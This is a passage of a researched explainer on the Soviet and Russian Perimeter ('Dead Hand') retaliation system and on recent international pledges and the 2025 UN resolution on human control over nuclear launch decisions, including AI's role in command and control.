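# Russia's Perimeter retaliation system and the norm of human control over nuclear launch

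## What does the rule that humans must decide on nuclear launch say?

Perimeter is a backup system in Russia's nuclear forces. The Soviet Union brought it into service in the mid-1980s, and Russia still operates it. If an attack destroys the normal links between the leadership and the missiles, Perimeter sends the launch order using command missiles, which carry a radio transmitter instead of a warhead and broadcast the order in flight. Western writers use the name Dead Hand for the wider arrangement, which lets retaliation go ahead without a fresh order from the leaders, who may be dead by then.

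Such an arrangement leaves part of retaliation to machines, and specialists disagree about how large a part. Since 2022, several nuclear-armed states have publicly promised that humans will keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and in December 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded human control over the systems that command them. Different governments wrote these few texts for different occasions, and the texts do not all cover the same things, although diplomats tend to speak of them as one norm. Their exact wording matters because a backup system could satisfy one text and violate another.

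### From warning to launch

Nuclear command and control means the people, procedures, sensors and links through which a state orders its nuclear weapons to launch, or keeps them from launching. The term's meaning varies by country. In China it refers mainly to software and applications, according to *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The American definition covers the whole infrastructure for monitoring the situation, planning, deciding, and directing and managing the forces. These systems all serve to warn leaders of an attack in time and let them carry out their nuclear plans.

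When a state's satellites and radars detect what looks like a missile launch against it, officers judge, with much help from computers, whether it is real. They report to the national command authority, the leaders entitled to authorise nuclear use, who decide whether to launch. If they do, staff turn the decision into an order, coded so that recipients can check that it is genuine, and send it through the command posts to the launch crews, who carry it out.

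Deciding, ordering and executing are separate acts that can be far apart in time or place. A president may decide and die before the order goes out. A commander may hold prior authorisation, a human decision made in advance that nuclear weapons be used if stated conditions arise. Some missiles will launch on a radio signal from elsewhere, whatever their own crew does. A human can therefore have decided on a launch even if nobody took any action afterwards.

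All of this has to happen quickly, because a long-range missile flies between Russia and the United States in about half an hour, and one from a submarine close to the coast may need less than fifteen minutes. One way to cope is launch on warning, in which the state fires when its sensors report an attack, before any incoming missile lands. It can then launch its missiles before they are destroyed and while its leaders are still alive to give the order, but the decision depends on the sensors being right. Su and colleagues recall the best-known failure, in 1983, when the Soviet Union's partly automated early-warning system, Oko, malfunctioned and showed an American missile attack that was not happening. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false. He made that judgement at the warning stage, well before any leader had to decide, so a rule that protected only human control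 over the final decision would not have protected his role.

The other option is retaliation after ride-out, in which a state absorbs the attack and then fires back with what survives. Nuclear explosions on a state's own soil are much harder to mistake than a warning signal. But someone with the authority to order retaliation must still be alive, and some link to the missiles must still work. An attacker may therefore try a decapitating strike, which aims to kill the leaders or cut their links to the missiles before they can order retaliation. The Soviet Union built Perimeter to counter that threat.

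Artificial intelligence has renewed interest in human control over nuclear launch. Su and colleagues find that discussion of AI in nuclear command and control centres on warning, targeting and decision support, all of which come before the order to launch. Faster analysis might give leaders more time to think. *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) reports that speakers at a forum of ban supporters in late 2026 feared the reverse, that AI could leave decision-makers less time to weigh their options in a crisis. Only some of the pledges cover these stages before the launch order.

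### The pledges of 2022 and 2024

None of the texts is a treaty or provides for inspection, and no court can enforce them. They are public political commitments, and a government that broke one would damage its reputation if others found out.

The earliest promise is also the widest in scope. In July 2022, five months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted a working paper, *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), to the review conference of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Much of the paper concerns other matters, such as testing and fissile material. Near the end of a list of measures to reduce nuclear risk, the three governments promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their sovereign decisions on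 using nuclear weapons.

"Informing" covers the satellites, the radars and the people who interpret them, while "executing" covers the transmission of the order and the launch itself. The promise therefore applies to the steps before and after the decision and, on a natural reading, to the decision as well, though oddly the sentence doesn't say so explicitly. It doesn't mention AI either, so it would apply to a fixed electronic circuit from 1985 as well as to a neural network. The governments made two similar promises alongside it. They said they would give leaders enough time to gather information in a crisis, and would keep the weapons under "persistent positive control" to prevent accidents and unauthorised detonations.

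The word "critical" is vague because the three governments did not list the actions it covers. They also described the commitment as consistent with long-standing policy, so by their own account they had nothing to change. The United States repeated the commitment in its Nuclear Posture Review that October, referring to a human "in the loop", but again did not list the actions. Three years later, Su and colleagues still found broad agreement that humans must keep control of nuclear decisions, but no clear definition of which actions that covers.

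American practice shows how much room this leaves. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by Daryl Kimball, executive director of the Arms Control Association, quotes the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces. In March 2026 that commander called AI and machine learning integral to the command's mission, for analysing and interpreting large streams of data. On a strict reading of "informing", some of that work might count as critical. The pledge does not forbid it, provided that people stay involved and in control. The government that made the pledge also judges whether they are.

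The pledge binds only France, the United Kingdom and the United States. The three governments had offered their list for the review conference to endorse, but the conference ended without an agreed final document.

More states backed the Seoul Blueprint for Action, which came out of a September 2024 summit in South Korea on responsible military AI. Some sixty governments endorsed it, most of them without nuclear weapons. Neither China nor Russia did, although China took part in the summit. The Blueprint closely follows the 2022 formula on nuclear weapons, calling for humans to keep control of, and stay involved in, the actions that inform a decision on nuclear use and those that carry it out. It therefore covers the same steps as the working paper. But its subject is AI in the military domain, so it covers older kinds of automation only marginally, if at all. Governments without nuclear weapons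 that endorsed the nuclear passage were stating a view about how other states should behave.

Two months later, on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement has drawn attention mostly because it was the first time China had joined a human-control pledge. Its wording is narrower than that of 2022 because it covers only the decision, not the steps before or after it.

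For example, software might judge a warning to be genuine and draw up three options for striking back. The president picks one, and a computer sends the order to the missiles without further human action. A human still controls the decision in the Lima sense. Under the 2022 formula, the state would also have to explain what part a human played in assessing the warning and in sending the order.

As worded, the Lima statement applies to any machine, since it does not specify a technology. But the two leaders made it while discussing military AI, and other governments have interpreted it in that context. Each side published its own account of the meeting, and there is no signed joint document. The statement binds China and the United States politically, but a promise made in conversation is easier for a successor to let lapse than one in a published doctrine, and Biden left office in January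 2025.

### Resolution 80/23

The UN General Assembly tried to turn these scattered promises into a demand on all nuclear-armed states with *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), usually cited as Resolution 80/23. Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico, none of which has nuclear weapons, proposed the text in October 2025, according to the United Nations' catalogue entry for the draft (2025). The Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Russia was one of the nine states that voted against it.

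The resolution's first operative paragraph covers every nuclear command system, however old its electronics, although the title suggests that the resolution is about AI. In that paragraph, the Assembly demands that, until states have eliminated nuclear weapons, "human control and oversight is maintained" over the weapons' command, control and communications systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology". The word "including" shows that AI systems are only one example of what the paragraph covers. In the third paragraph, the Assembly calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures, and repeats the demand for human control without mentioning AI.

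In the second, narrower paragraph, the Assembly urges nuclear-weapon states to adopt and publish national policies affirming that people will keep control and oversight of any command system that integrates AI, and that no such system will "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It also urges them to put these assurances into practice and, if they wish and national security allows, to tell the relevant forums how they do so. "Nuclear-weapon States" is the NPT's term for China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. It is unclear whether the Assembly also meant India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan, but Russia is covered either way.

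The scope of that paragraph depends on what counts as AI, which the Assembly did not define. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026), a commentary from the Singapore institute RSIS, defines AI as systems trained on large sets of data, as opposed to systems that follow pre-programmed rules. Under that definition, which is sensible for most purposes, the resolution's one explicit assurance against a machine starting a nuclear decision by itself would cover a language model but not a simple automatic device that fires when three sensors agree. The first paragraph would still cover such a device, but there the Assembly requires only that humans have control and oversight, without specifying what that involves.

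The grammar of the resolution's first paragraph favours the wider reading, because the word "including" otherwise seems to have no purpose. However, the title and most of the preamble support the narrower reading, that the resolution is about AI alone. In the preamble, the Assembly worries about hallucinations, biased training data and "shortened action and response windows".

Biden and Xi had spoken about human control over a decision, but the Assembly wrote about human control over systems of command, control and communications. That control must extend at least to the sending of orders. Whether it extends to early-warning satellites depends on whose definition of those systems is used, since Su and colleagues found that the American definition is much broader than the Chinese one. In the preamble, the Assembly named the "decision to launch" among the most sensitive stages, which implies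 that it had other stages of a launch in mind too.

In the preamble, the Assembly took note of the Lima statement and then of a second affirmation, which repeats the 2022 formula almost word for word. It credited this affirmation only to France and the United Kingdom, although the United States had co-written the formula. It also placed the formula in a passage about AI, a subject absent from the 2022 paper. Its call for "other similar explicit declarations" appears in the passage on the Lima statement, before the 2022 formula, so it offered other states the narrower of the two pledges as a model.

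The verb "demands" is strong for a General Assembly text, but under the UN Charter the Assembly can only recommend such things to states. Mennesson and Harjani say that the resolution is not legally binding, but they think it creates some expectations about responsible conduct in a field that governments have kept closed. That may well be true for the states that voted in favour. The claim is weaker for Russia, which voted against the resolution and has made no politically binding promises on this subject in the texts described so far.

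One question about the wording of all these texts is what "control" means. Su and colleagues observe that each country has its own understanding of it, and may equate it with a human in the loop, where the machine waits until a person acts, or a human on the loop, where the machine goes ahead unless a person stops it. If the officer responsible for a launch order is dead or cut off, a system with a human in the loop does not fire, while one with a human on the loop does. "Involvement", the word used in 2022, sounds more like a human in the loop. "Oversight", the word used in 2025, could describe a human on the loop, although the Assembly asked for control as well.

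The pledges also don't require the human decision to come after the attack has begun, or within any stated time before the launch. A leader who authorises a launch in advance and dies before it happens has, in some sense, made that decision.

### What 2026 added

States had several chances in 2026 to tighten the language. In June they met in Geneva for informal exchanges on military AI, which the Assembly had set up through a companion resolution. Most of the discussion concerned conventional warfare, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026), but numerous participants insisted that humans, not machines, must make decisions on nuclear use. Their statements are not binding, and they also follow the narrow model, which centres on the decision.

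India, which had abstained on Resolution 80/23, addressed the subject at the Conference on Disarmament, the UN-linked negotiating body in Geneva. Ballawar (2026), in *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, interprets both the Indian statement and the resolution as expressing the conviction that human judgement must remain at the core of nuclear decision-making. If that reading is right, India has come close to making its own pledge of human control, separate from the General Assembly resolution but again concerned with the decision.

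In the last paragraph of Resolution 80/23, the Assembly put the matter on the provisional agenda of its next session, which opened in September 2026. On 3 November, Mexico's foreign minister, Roberto Velasco, said the Mexican-led initiative aimed to ensure that humans, never AI, make the decision when weapons of mass destruction are involved. That would extend the subject beyond nuclear weapons and, at least in his summary, limit it to AI. *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva* (Luna, 2026) reported the remarks and did not mention a vote. Like Resolution 80/23, any later Assembly text on the subject would be a recommendation.

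The most recent call for human control came on 4 December 2026, when the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons outright for its members, ended their first review conference. They called on all nuclear-armed countries to ensure human control over their arsenals, citing the risks of AI and other new technologies in nuclear command and control. The treaty is legally binding on its parties, but this appeal was addressed to states outside it, and all nine nuclear-armed countries boycotted the meeting (Lederer, 2026, *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*).

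## How does Perimeter work, and what was it built for?

Perimeter grew out of a Soviet decision, made around 1970, about when to strike back.

In the second half of the 1960s, Soviet design bureaus competed to sell the government their missiles, and each had its own theory of how to use them in a war. People in the industry called this dispute the "small civil war". According to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, a high-level commission settled it by recommending a "deep second strike", or retaliation after riding out an attack. This strategy required hardened silos and favoured missiles with several warheads each, because a few surviving missiles could then hit many targets.

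Soviet planners also considered launch on warning but rejected it. Podvig, who runs a research project on Russian nuclear forces, gives two main reasons. First, American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy most of the Soviet silos, so waiting was less risky than it might seem. Second, the Soviet Union, unlike the United States, had no radars far beyond its own territory, so its leaders would learn of an attack too late to make a considered decision before it arrived. Satellites could provide independent confirmation of an attack but very little extra time.

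Soviet planners needed only a small number of missiles to survive an attack. In one Soviet document that Podvig cites, the military expected to lose about 85 percent of its mobile launchers but estimated that the rest could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

The survivors would still need an order to fire, and the Soviet Union was especially exposed to a decapitating strike because so few people could give that order. Blair (2014) contrasts this with the United States, where successive presidents gave generals and admirals conditional authority to launch. Delegating that authority was unacceptable in the Soviet Union's highly centralised political culture, so its leaders instead dug deep command bunkers and built what Blair calls a "dead hand" apparatus.

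Some sources dispute that the Soviet Union planned only to ride out an attack before retaliating. Blair writes that it also adopted launch on warning, following the United States. In *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, Hines (1995) interviewed former Soviet officers and officials and found that the military would have preferred to strike first but was deeply pessimistic about its chances, so it prepared extensively for both launch on tactical warning and pure retaliation. Even *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited, describes launch on warning as the main option in Soviet doctrine.

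Some of this disagreement is about terminology. In the early 1980s, according to Podvig, the Soviet Union began preparing its forces to fire after the first warheads of an attack had landed but before the rest had. Western writers have often translated the Russian term for this as "launch on warning", although the order would come only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. The translation probably doesn't explain everything Hines heard. Most likely, the Soviet military kept several options open, and Perimeter was part of the slowest one.

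### From alarm to launch order

Podvig's account of the procedure relies heavily on a 2003 book by Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who helped build Perimeter. The account describes Soviet practice, and Russia may have changed some details since.

In peacetime the missiles cannot carry out a launch order even if somebody sends one, because the equipment that would transmit and execute it is not in working condition. Gennady Khromov, a Soviet defence official whom Podvig interviewed in 2002, recalled that the designers aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as probable as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

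An alarm from the early-warning system starts the procedure. Computers sort what the satellites and radars detect into threat levels, such as a single target, a group of targets or a massive launch. Officers at lower command centres then probably have to confirm the alarm before it goes to the General Staff, the military's central planning and command body. Podvig thinks an alarm for a massive launch may go up automatically, before the officers evaluate it.

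The duty officer at the General Staff's command centre then contacts the leaders over a secure network called Kavkaz and sets up a conference call. Podvig believes the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff must all take part, though he says there is no reliable information on exactly who is required. Humans control this stage, and the leaders can talk, disagree and decide to do nothing.

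If they agree to act, they send the preliminary command using portable terminals called Cheget, the Russian "nuclear briefcases". This command connects the links along which a launch order could travel. Because it does not order a launch, Podvig argues, leaders would not find it prohibitively hard to send. Sources differ on how many people must authorize it. Ryabikhin writes in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (2019) that permission takes effect only when codes arrive from at least two of the three briefcases. According to the 2001 chapter, only the supreme commander, meaning the president or, in Soviet times, the general secretary, could send the command, and could do so before any alarm if a crisis had already put the forces on high alert.

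The General Staff then waits for positive confirmation of an attack, which would normally mean nuclear detonations on the country's own territory. Instruments detect the detonations. Thompson (2009) lists seismic, radiation and air pressure sensors in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, a magazine article based partly on interviews with Yarynich.

Once the detonations are confirmed, the leaders can order a launch or decline to. Podvig thinks Soviet leaders might not have answered a single missile, or even a single nuclear explosion, because they would have presumed it was an accident. If the leaders order a launch, the General Staff sends the order with a code proving that it is genuine and further codes that release the weapons. Normally, missile crews receive the order and launch the missiles.

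The 2001 chapter describes another lock, under which the equipment would accept a launch order only after the early-warning system had transmitted a "missile attack" signal. In a first strike there would be no such signal, so someone at the central command post would have to generate one by hand, on the orders of both the supreme commander and the defence minister. The supreme commander therefore could not start a nuclear war alone. Although the procedure was built around waiting for explosions, in this version the leaders still needed the warning signal to unlock their forces.

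### When the leaders don't answer

Everything so far depends on the leaders surviving until the explosions. The backup branch exists because they might not.

The preliminary command also gives at least one reserve command post conditional authority to issue a launch order. Reserve command posts are protected or airborne headquarters that can take over if the main ones are lost. The best-known is inside a mountain in the Urals. Before it can act, a post must have confirmed nuclear explosions on national territory and lost contact with both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post.

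Each condition guards against a different mistake. If broken communications alone were enough, a severed cable or a power failure might lead to a launch. Explosions alone are not enough either, because the reserve post could then fire while the leaders were still alive and deciding not to. The post has no authority until the preliminary command arrives, so its officers cannot launch on their own on an ordinary day.

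The published descriptions agree on these conditions, with small variations. In an interview on Daily Kos (2009), the journalist David Hoffman described three or four duty officers in a concrete globe deep underground outside Moscow. Their checklist asked whether the switch was on, whether the lines to the Kremlin and the commanders were cut, and whether there was seismic and other evidence of nuclear strikes. Thompson adds a timer. If there has been an explosion but the General Staff can still be reached, and 15 minutes to an hour pass without further signs of attack, the system shuts itself down on the assumption that living officials can give any order needed.

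This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the descriptions share sources. The 2001 chapter relies mostly on Blair and Yarynich, and according to its notes there is "almost no information" about the Russian system. Thompson interviewed both men, and Podvig cites Yarynich and the 2001 book for the reserve post's conditions. The general outline is probably right, because it also fits what Podvig has found in Soviet documents, but much less evidence supports a detail such as Thompson's timer.

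The table below shows how the procedure applies in five situations. "Reachable" means the reserve post can still communicate with the leadership or the General Staff.

| Situation | Preliminary command sent? | Detonations confirmed? | Leaders or General Staff reachable? | What the procedure permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A surprise strike kills the leaders before they can act | No | Yes | No | No launch. The reserve post has no authority, and the links cannot carry an order. |
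| Sensors report an attack, but nothing has landed | Yes | No | Yes | The leaders can wait, or stand down if the alarm proves false. The reserve post may not act. |
| Communications fail during an alarm | Yes | No | No | The reserve post must go on waiting. |
| Warheads land and the leaders survive | Yes | Yes | Yes | The leaders decide whether to launch. The reserve post may not act. |
| Warheads land and nobody answers | Yes | Yes | No | The reserve post may issue the launch order itself. |

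The first row shows a gap in the system. Under this procedure, Perimeter could retaliate only if someone had sent the preliminary command while still able to, although popular accounts suggest that it would avenge any attack. (The 2001 chapter is slightly less definite, and says that a launch order "probably" could not go out without the command.) An attacker who killed the leaders before the conference call would defeat the system unless a surviving member of the national command authority could still send the command. This gives leaders a reason to send it early in a crisis, which the 2001 chapter says they could do.

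Sending it early is risky, though, because only two conditions then remain before the reserve post can order a launch. In a long conventional war, bombing might satisfy one by cutting the post's links to Moscow, and a single nuclear explosion, even an accidental one, might then satisfy the other. The leaders could choose to overlook a lone explosion, but officers who had lost contact with them would have to judge for themselves what it meant. None of the published accounts gives the number of detonations the post must confirm.

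The arrangement also complicates Blair's contrast with the United States. Through the preliminary command, Soviet leaders did give subordinates conditional authority to launch, which Blair says they could not tolerate. But they would give it only in a crisis or under attack, perhaps minutes before it was needed, and they could withdraw it if the alarm proved false. There is a separate dispute over whether an officer at the reserve post would always make the final decision or the equipment could launch without one.

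### The command missiles

Perimeter can get a launch order from a buried command post to the missiles even if an attack has destroyed the cables, radio masts and intermediate headquarters. Podvig (2026) points out in *Is the Dead Hand back?* that it is only one of many systems for delivering launch orders, and it can carry an order from the president just as well as one from a reserve post.

When the Perimeter command post receives the order, it launches its command missiles. According to the 2001 chapter, these missiles transmit the order and the release codes continuously for 20 to 50 minutes. From high altitude, their signals can reach missile fields across a very large area without relying on surviving ground infrastructure.

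The Soviet Union first adapted the MR UR-100, a silo-based intercontinental missile that NATO called the SS-17, into a command missile, whose designation Ryabikhin gives as 15A11. Modified versions of two road-mobile missiles followed, first the intermediate-range Pioneer (SS-20) and then the intercontinental RT-2PM (SS-25). By 2001, a version of the RT-2PM called Perimeter-RTs was in use.

Missiles in silos launch without their crews when they receive the broadcast. Both Podvig and the 2001 chapter are explicit about this, and it is the clearest fully automatic step in the procedure. In an ordinary launch, the officers at a regimental command post would have to carry out the order. In a Perimeter launch, they may be dead, and even if they are alive they have nothing to do, so nobody at the silo can notice that something is wrong or refuse to launch.

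The other forces depend more on people. The 2001 chapter says that submarines and bombers could probably receive the signal directly from the command missiles or through the relay stations that normally transmit their orders. Podvig writes that in later versions the broadcast also reached mobile missile regiments. But neither source describes these forces as firing without their crews, so officers on a submarine, for example, may still have to carry out the order.

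### Machines at the warning stage

An automatic launch from a silo would come at the end of the process, after a human decision to send the preliminary command and after nuclear explosions. Podvig (2026) sees more danger in automating the earlier steps, the assessment of early-warning data and the issuing of the preliminary command, where machines already do much of the work.

According to Ryabikhin, the designers of the early-warning system wanted as little human involvement as possible. They reasoned that highly qualified specialists had written the decision algorithm and had repeatedly tested and improved it, while an operator on shift had less training and might be in any emotional state. The system therefore changes the threat level by itself. The operator reports over a separate channel that the system has issued a warning, and can argue that the information should not be passed on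 because it is mistaken or unimportant.

According to Ryabikhin, the satellite system originally had a visual channel that let a person evaluate what was happening, but the designers later removed it. Petrov checked for visual confirmation before he dismissed the 1983 alarm. If Ryabikhin is right and nothing has replaced that channel, an officer in Petrov's position today would have less evidence for overruling the computer.

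Officers further down the chain of command have also caught a mistake. Yarynich's book, as Podvig retells it, describes how the command centre of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operate Russia's land-based nuclear missiles, once sent out a preliminary command in error. One missile division followed the procedure and raised its readiness, but all the others recognised the command as a mistake. The incident suggests a weakness in the safeguards, since the preliminary command is supposed to require the involvement of the country's leaders.

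### Buying time for the leaders

The less time leaders have after an alarm, the more tempted they are to fire before they are killed, even though the alarm may be false.

Soviet warning time was shrinking while Perimeter was being developed. In December 1983 the United States began placing Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Thompson writes that Soviet planners then assumed they would have only 10 to 15 minutes between detecting an attack on radar and the first impact.

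Perimeter's defenders argue that it makes waiting much less dangerous, because a leader no longer has to choose between firing on a doubtful radar picture and possibly never firing at all. A leader who sees an ambiguous signal can switch the system on and do nothing more. If the signal was a flock of geese, the system stands down. If it was missiles, explosions will confirm the attack, and the reserve post can retaliate even if the leader is dead.

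Thompson heard this argument from Yarynich and from Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official. Zheleznyakov said the purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists", meaning people on the Soviet side who might press for an early launch but would have no need to hurry if revenge was certain. In an NPR interview carried by KPBS (2009), Thompson went further and said, "It was built to deter the Soviet Union."

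This argument is sound if the leaders really do trust the bunker, the sensors and the command missiles, but the historical evidence for it is weaker. That evidence comes from two former insiders talking more than twenty years later, one of whom had helped build the system and was visibly proud of it. Podvig reaches a similar conclusion from the design of the procedure. It let the leaders put off the decision until an attack was certain, and because a small surviving force was enough for retaliation, they were under no pressure to use their missiles or lose them. But there is no public record of a Soviet or Russian leader holding back in a real alarm because of Perimeter. Petrov's false alarm is not an example, because it happened before the system entered service.

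Perimeter also removes only one of the reasons to launch quickly, the fear that the leaders will die before they can give the order. It does not protect the missiles, many of which would be destroyed in their silos while the leaders waited. Podvig argues that Soviet planners could accept such losses, and the document on mobile launchers supports this. Still, in the early 1980s the same government undertook a massive programme to let its missiles take off during an attack, even when neighbouring silos had been hit. It would hardly have needed that programme if the military had been content to retaliate with whatever missiles survived.

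As a survivable backup, Perimeter lets a president wait for nuclear explosions before retaliating, but does not require it. Podvig accepts that the Soviet system technically allowed a launch on warning alone, though having so little time would have made that risky. Since 2020, Russia's published nuclear doctrine has listed reliable data on a ballistic missile attack among the conditions in which Russia may use nuclear weapons, and in 2024 the government widened this to cover a massive launch of aircraft and other weapons. Podvig suspects that the wording may be meant to keep an attacker guessing, and that the basic procedure has not changed because the geography is the same. He may be right, but Perimeter's existence does not show whether Russia would still wait.

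### Why keep it secret?

A system like this could also have deterred the United States, because an enemy has much less reason to try a decapitating strike if retaliation will follow anyway. But this works only if the enemy knows about the system. Stanley Kubrick made that point in his 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet ambassador has to explain why his country built a doomsday machine without telling anyone.

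Moscow also kept Perimeter secret. George Shultz, the American secretary of state when it entered service, told Thompson that he had never heard of it. Yuli Kvitsinsky, who led Soviet arms negotiators at the time, said his own side had never told him about it.

In the NPR interview, Thompson gave three reasons for keeping the system secret. One was that the Soviet military was secretive by habit, which Kvitsinsky's experience bears out. Another was that if the Americans knew about the system, they might find a way to disable, deceive or destroy it. This risk is serious because knowing the conditions for a launch would help an attacker prevent one. An attacker who knew that a working line to the General Staff would hold back the reserve post might try to fake such a line, or might try to strike before the leaders could send the preliminary command.

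Thompson's third reason was that the system was there to restrain Soviet leaders, so the Americans did not need to know about it. That explains why the system could work in secret, but not why the Soviets kept it secret. Telling Washington would not have made Soviet leaders less patient, and might also have deterred an attack. When the interviewer, Guy Raz, pointed out that the United States had publicised its own missile defence programme as a deterrent, Thompson replied that the Soviets thought very differently about deterrence.

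At least some people in Moscow saw the value of telling the enemy about the system. Podvig cites Soviet documents showing that officials in the 1980s discussed a version that they would switch on in a crisis while notifying the adversary, presumably to discourage a decapitating strike. The idea did not win enough support among the leadership.

Besides saying nothing about Perimeter, the Soviet Union never tried to explain to the United States that its procedures emphasised retaliation, delayed the decision and guarded against decapitation. Podvig doubts that the Americans would have believed it. Moscow's 1982 pledge not to use nuclear weapons first met considerable scepticism because Washington had interpreted the Soviet missile programme of the 1970s as an attempt to gain a first-strike capability. A claim that Soviet commanders would wait for an attack to land before retaliating might have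 met the same scepticism.

By 2009 Yarynich had come to think the secrecy was a mistake. He told Thompson that Perimeter had restrained Soviet leaders in the worst years of the Cold War, and might now deter future enemies if Russia made it public. He thought staying silent would only add to the risk in the next crisis. He was nervous about saying even this much, and kept looking over his shoulder during the interview in a Washington restaurant.

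## Did the Soviet Union ever take the human decision out?

Moscow kept Perimeter secret, so most of what outsiders know about who would have made the final decision comes from one Communist Party memorandum and a few former insiders who spoke only after the Cold War. Nobody seriously disputes that someone at the top had to switch the system on, or that missiles in silos would then launch on a signal from the command missiles, without action by their crews. The dispute is about what happens between those two steps, at the reserve command post. In automated mode, machines gather the signals and an officer decides whether to send the launch order. In automatic mode, the equipment sends the order itself once the conditions are met.

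### Blair's machine and Yarynich's officers

On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two long-range Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart in what looked like an ordinary test. Nine years later, *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993), published in the New York Times, explained what the Soviet military had been practising. From a simulated war room in Leningrad, the General Staff had sent what Blair called a "fail deadly" message to a radio station near Moscow. The message contained part of the codes needed to unlock the missiles, so the station could act by itself. The station then sent a launch order to a command missile at the Kapustin Yar test site. That missile flew within radio range of Kazakhstan and relayed the order to an SS-18, a heavy intercontinental missile, which left its silo and flew towards Kamchatka.

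Blair wrote that in a real war, electronic devices would detect nearby nuclear explosions and the loss of contact with the General Staff. The apparatus would then compose the launch order, including unlock codes, and transmit it through a buried antenna. Only "a small team" had to be present to carry out "certain mechanical procedures", and the rest was "totally automated".

Blair described people in the room but did not say whether they had a choice, and many readers took his account to mean that a machine would start the retaliation. If the equipment composed the order but an officer had to turn a key to send it, the officer could still have stopped it by refusing. The 1984 exercise does not show whether the officers had that choice. American sensors could confirm that two missiles had flown, and the flights fit Blair's account of how the order travelled, but outside observers could not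 see what the people in the radio station did.

Blair had unusually good access for an outsider. He was a former launch-control officer for American Minuteman missiles and a former Pentagon official, as The Independent noted at the time, and he had conducted scores of long interviews with officers in charge of the Russian arsenal. Other Americans had mixed reactions to his account, according to a New York Times report carried by the Roanoke Times (1993). Some intelligence officials doubted the story because the evidence they had did not support it. Stephen Meyer, an expert on the Russian military who had advised the CIA, found it "quite credible" and said that Blair had supplied the link between pieces that specialists already knew. Robert Gates, a former director of the CIA, felt instinctively that the Soviets would not have done such a thing, but he would not rule it out. They were all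 judging the story's plausibility, and none of them offered separate evidence about the bunker.

Yarynich was one of Blair's sources. Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the exiled Russian businessman and opponent of the Kremlin, names him as the source in *Could a machine give Russia’s nuclear launch order?* (2026). Khodorkovsky reports that Yarynich later clarified that officers in a protected post still decided whether to send the launch order.

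If Khodorkovsky is right about the source, Blair heard about the system partly from Yarynich, who then corrected the impression Blair's article had left, so the two are not independent witnesses. Blair's other interviewees may have told him something different, but he did not name them, so nobody can compare their accounts.

Blair's wording later became stronger. In one article he no longer mentioned the small team, and wrote that radio nodes near Moscow could launch the communications rockets by remote control, and that these rockets could launch nearly the whole missile force "without human intervention". When a reader quoted this passage on Pavel Podvig's website in 2006, Podvig answered that Blair was mixing up different aspects of the problem. He wrote that missiles could indeed leave their silos without action by the local crews, but that this had little or nothing to do with an automatic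 response to an attack. Podvig's criticism seems fair, because "without human intervention" is accurate for the silos, but Blair offered no new evidence in the quoted passage that it was also true of the command post.

Yarynich is the best-placed witness that humans kept the launch decision. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009) reports that he had served in both the Strategic Rocket Forces and the General Staff, and he knew the system from the inside. But he was also proud of it, which gave him a motive to emphasize the officers' role, and he could not know how they would behave if the system were used. "We remove unique responsibility from high politicians and the military," he said in an interview excerpted in History News Network's *Russians had an actual Doomsday Machine*. By his own account, some of that responsibility passed to a few duty officers underground.

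Thompson's *Wired* article (2009) and David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*, both well known, agree with him, but they draw on Yarynich and so add little independent support. Hoffman also said in the Daily Kos interview that the Soviets drew up plans for a fully automatic system, with no men in the bunker, but backed off because even they found it too risky. He uses "Dead Hand" for this abandoned plan and "Perimeter" for the system the Soviet Union built. Other writers use the names interchangeably, so a claim that the Dead Hand existed may refer to either one.

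Hoffman and Yarynich differed on how much protection the officers offered. *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, a student paper by Beudot that draws heavily on Hoffman's book, quotes Yarynich describing the officers as a "last layer of sanity". He thought they might refuse to retaliate, since there would be little point once half the globe was gone. Hoffman thought a well-drilled crew "would naturally push the button" if its checklist was complete. Beudot also reports, from Hoffman's book, that many Soviet officers who received a launch order in earlier exercises tried to call headquarters back to check it. The officers in the bunker could not have done that, because they would have authority only after losing contact with headquarters.

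### What Soviet insiders told Hines

More evidence comes from interviews that John Hines, a former American military analyst, and his team conducted for the Pentagon. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) collects the records. As far as anyone can tell, these accounts do not depend on Yarynich. Four interviewees discussed an automatic trigger, and they split two against two.

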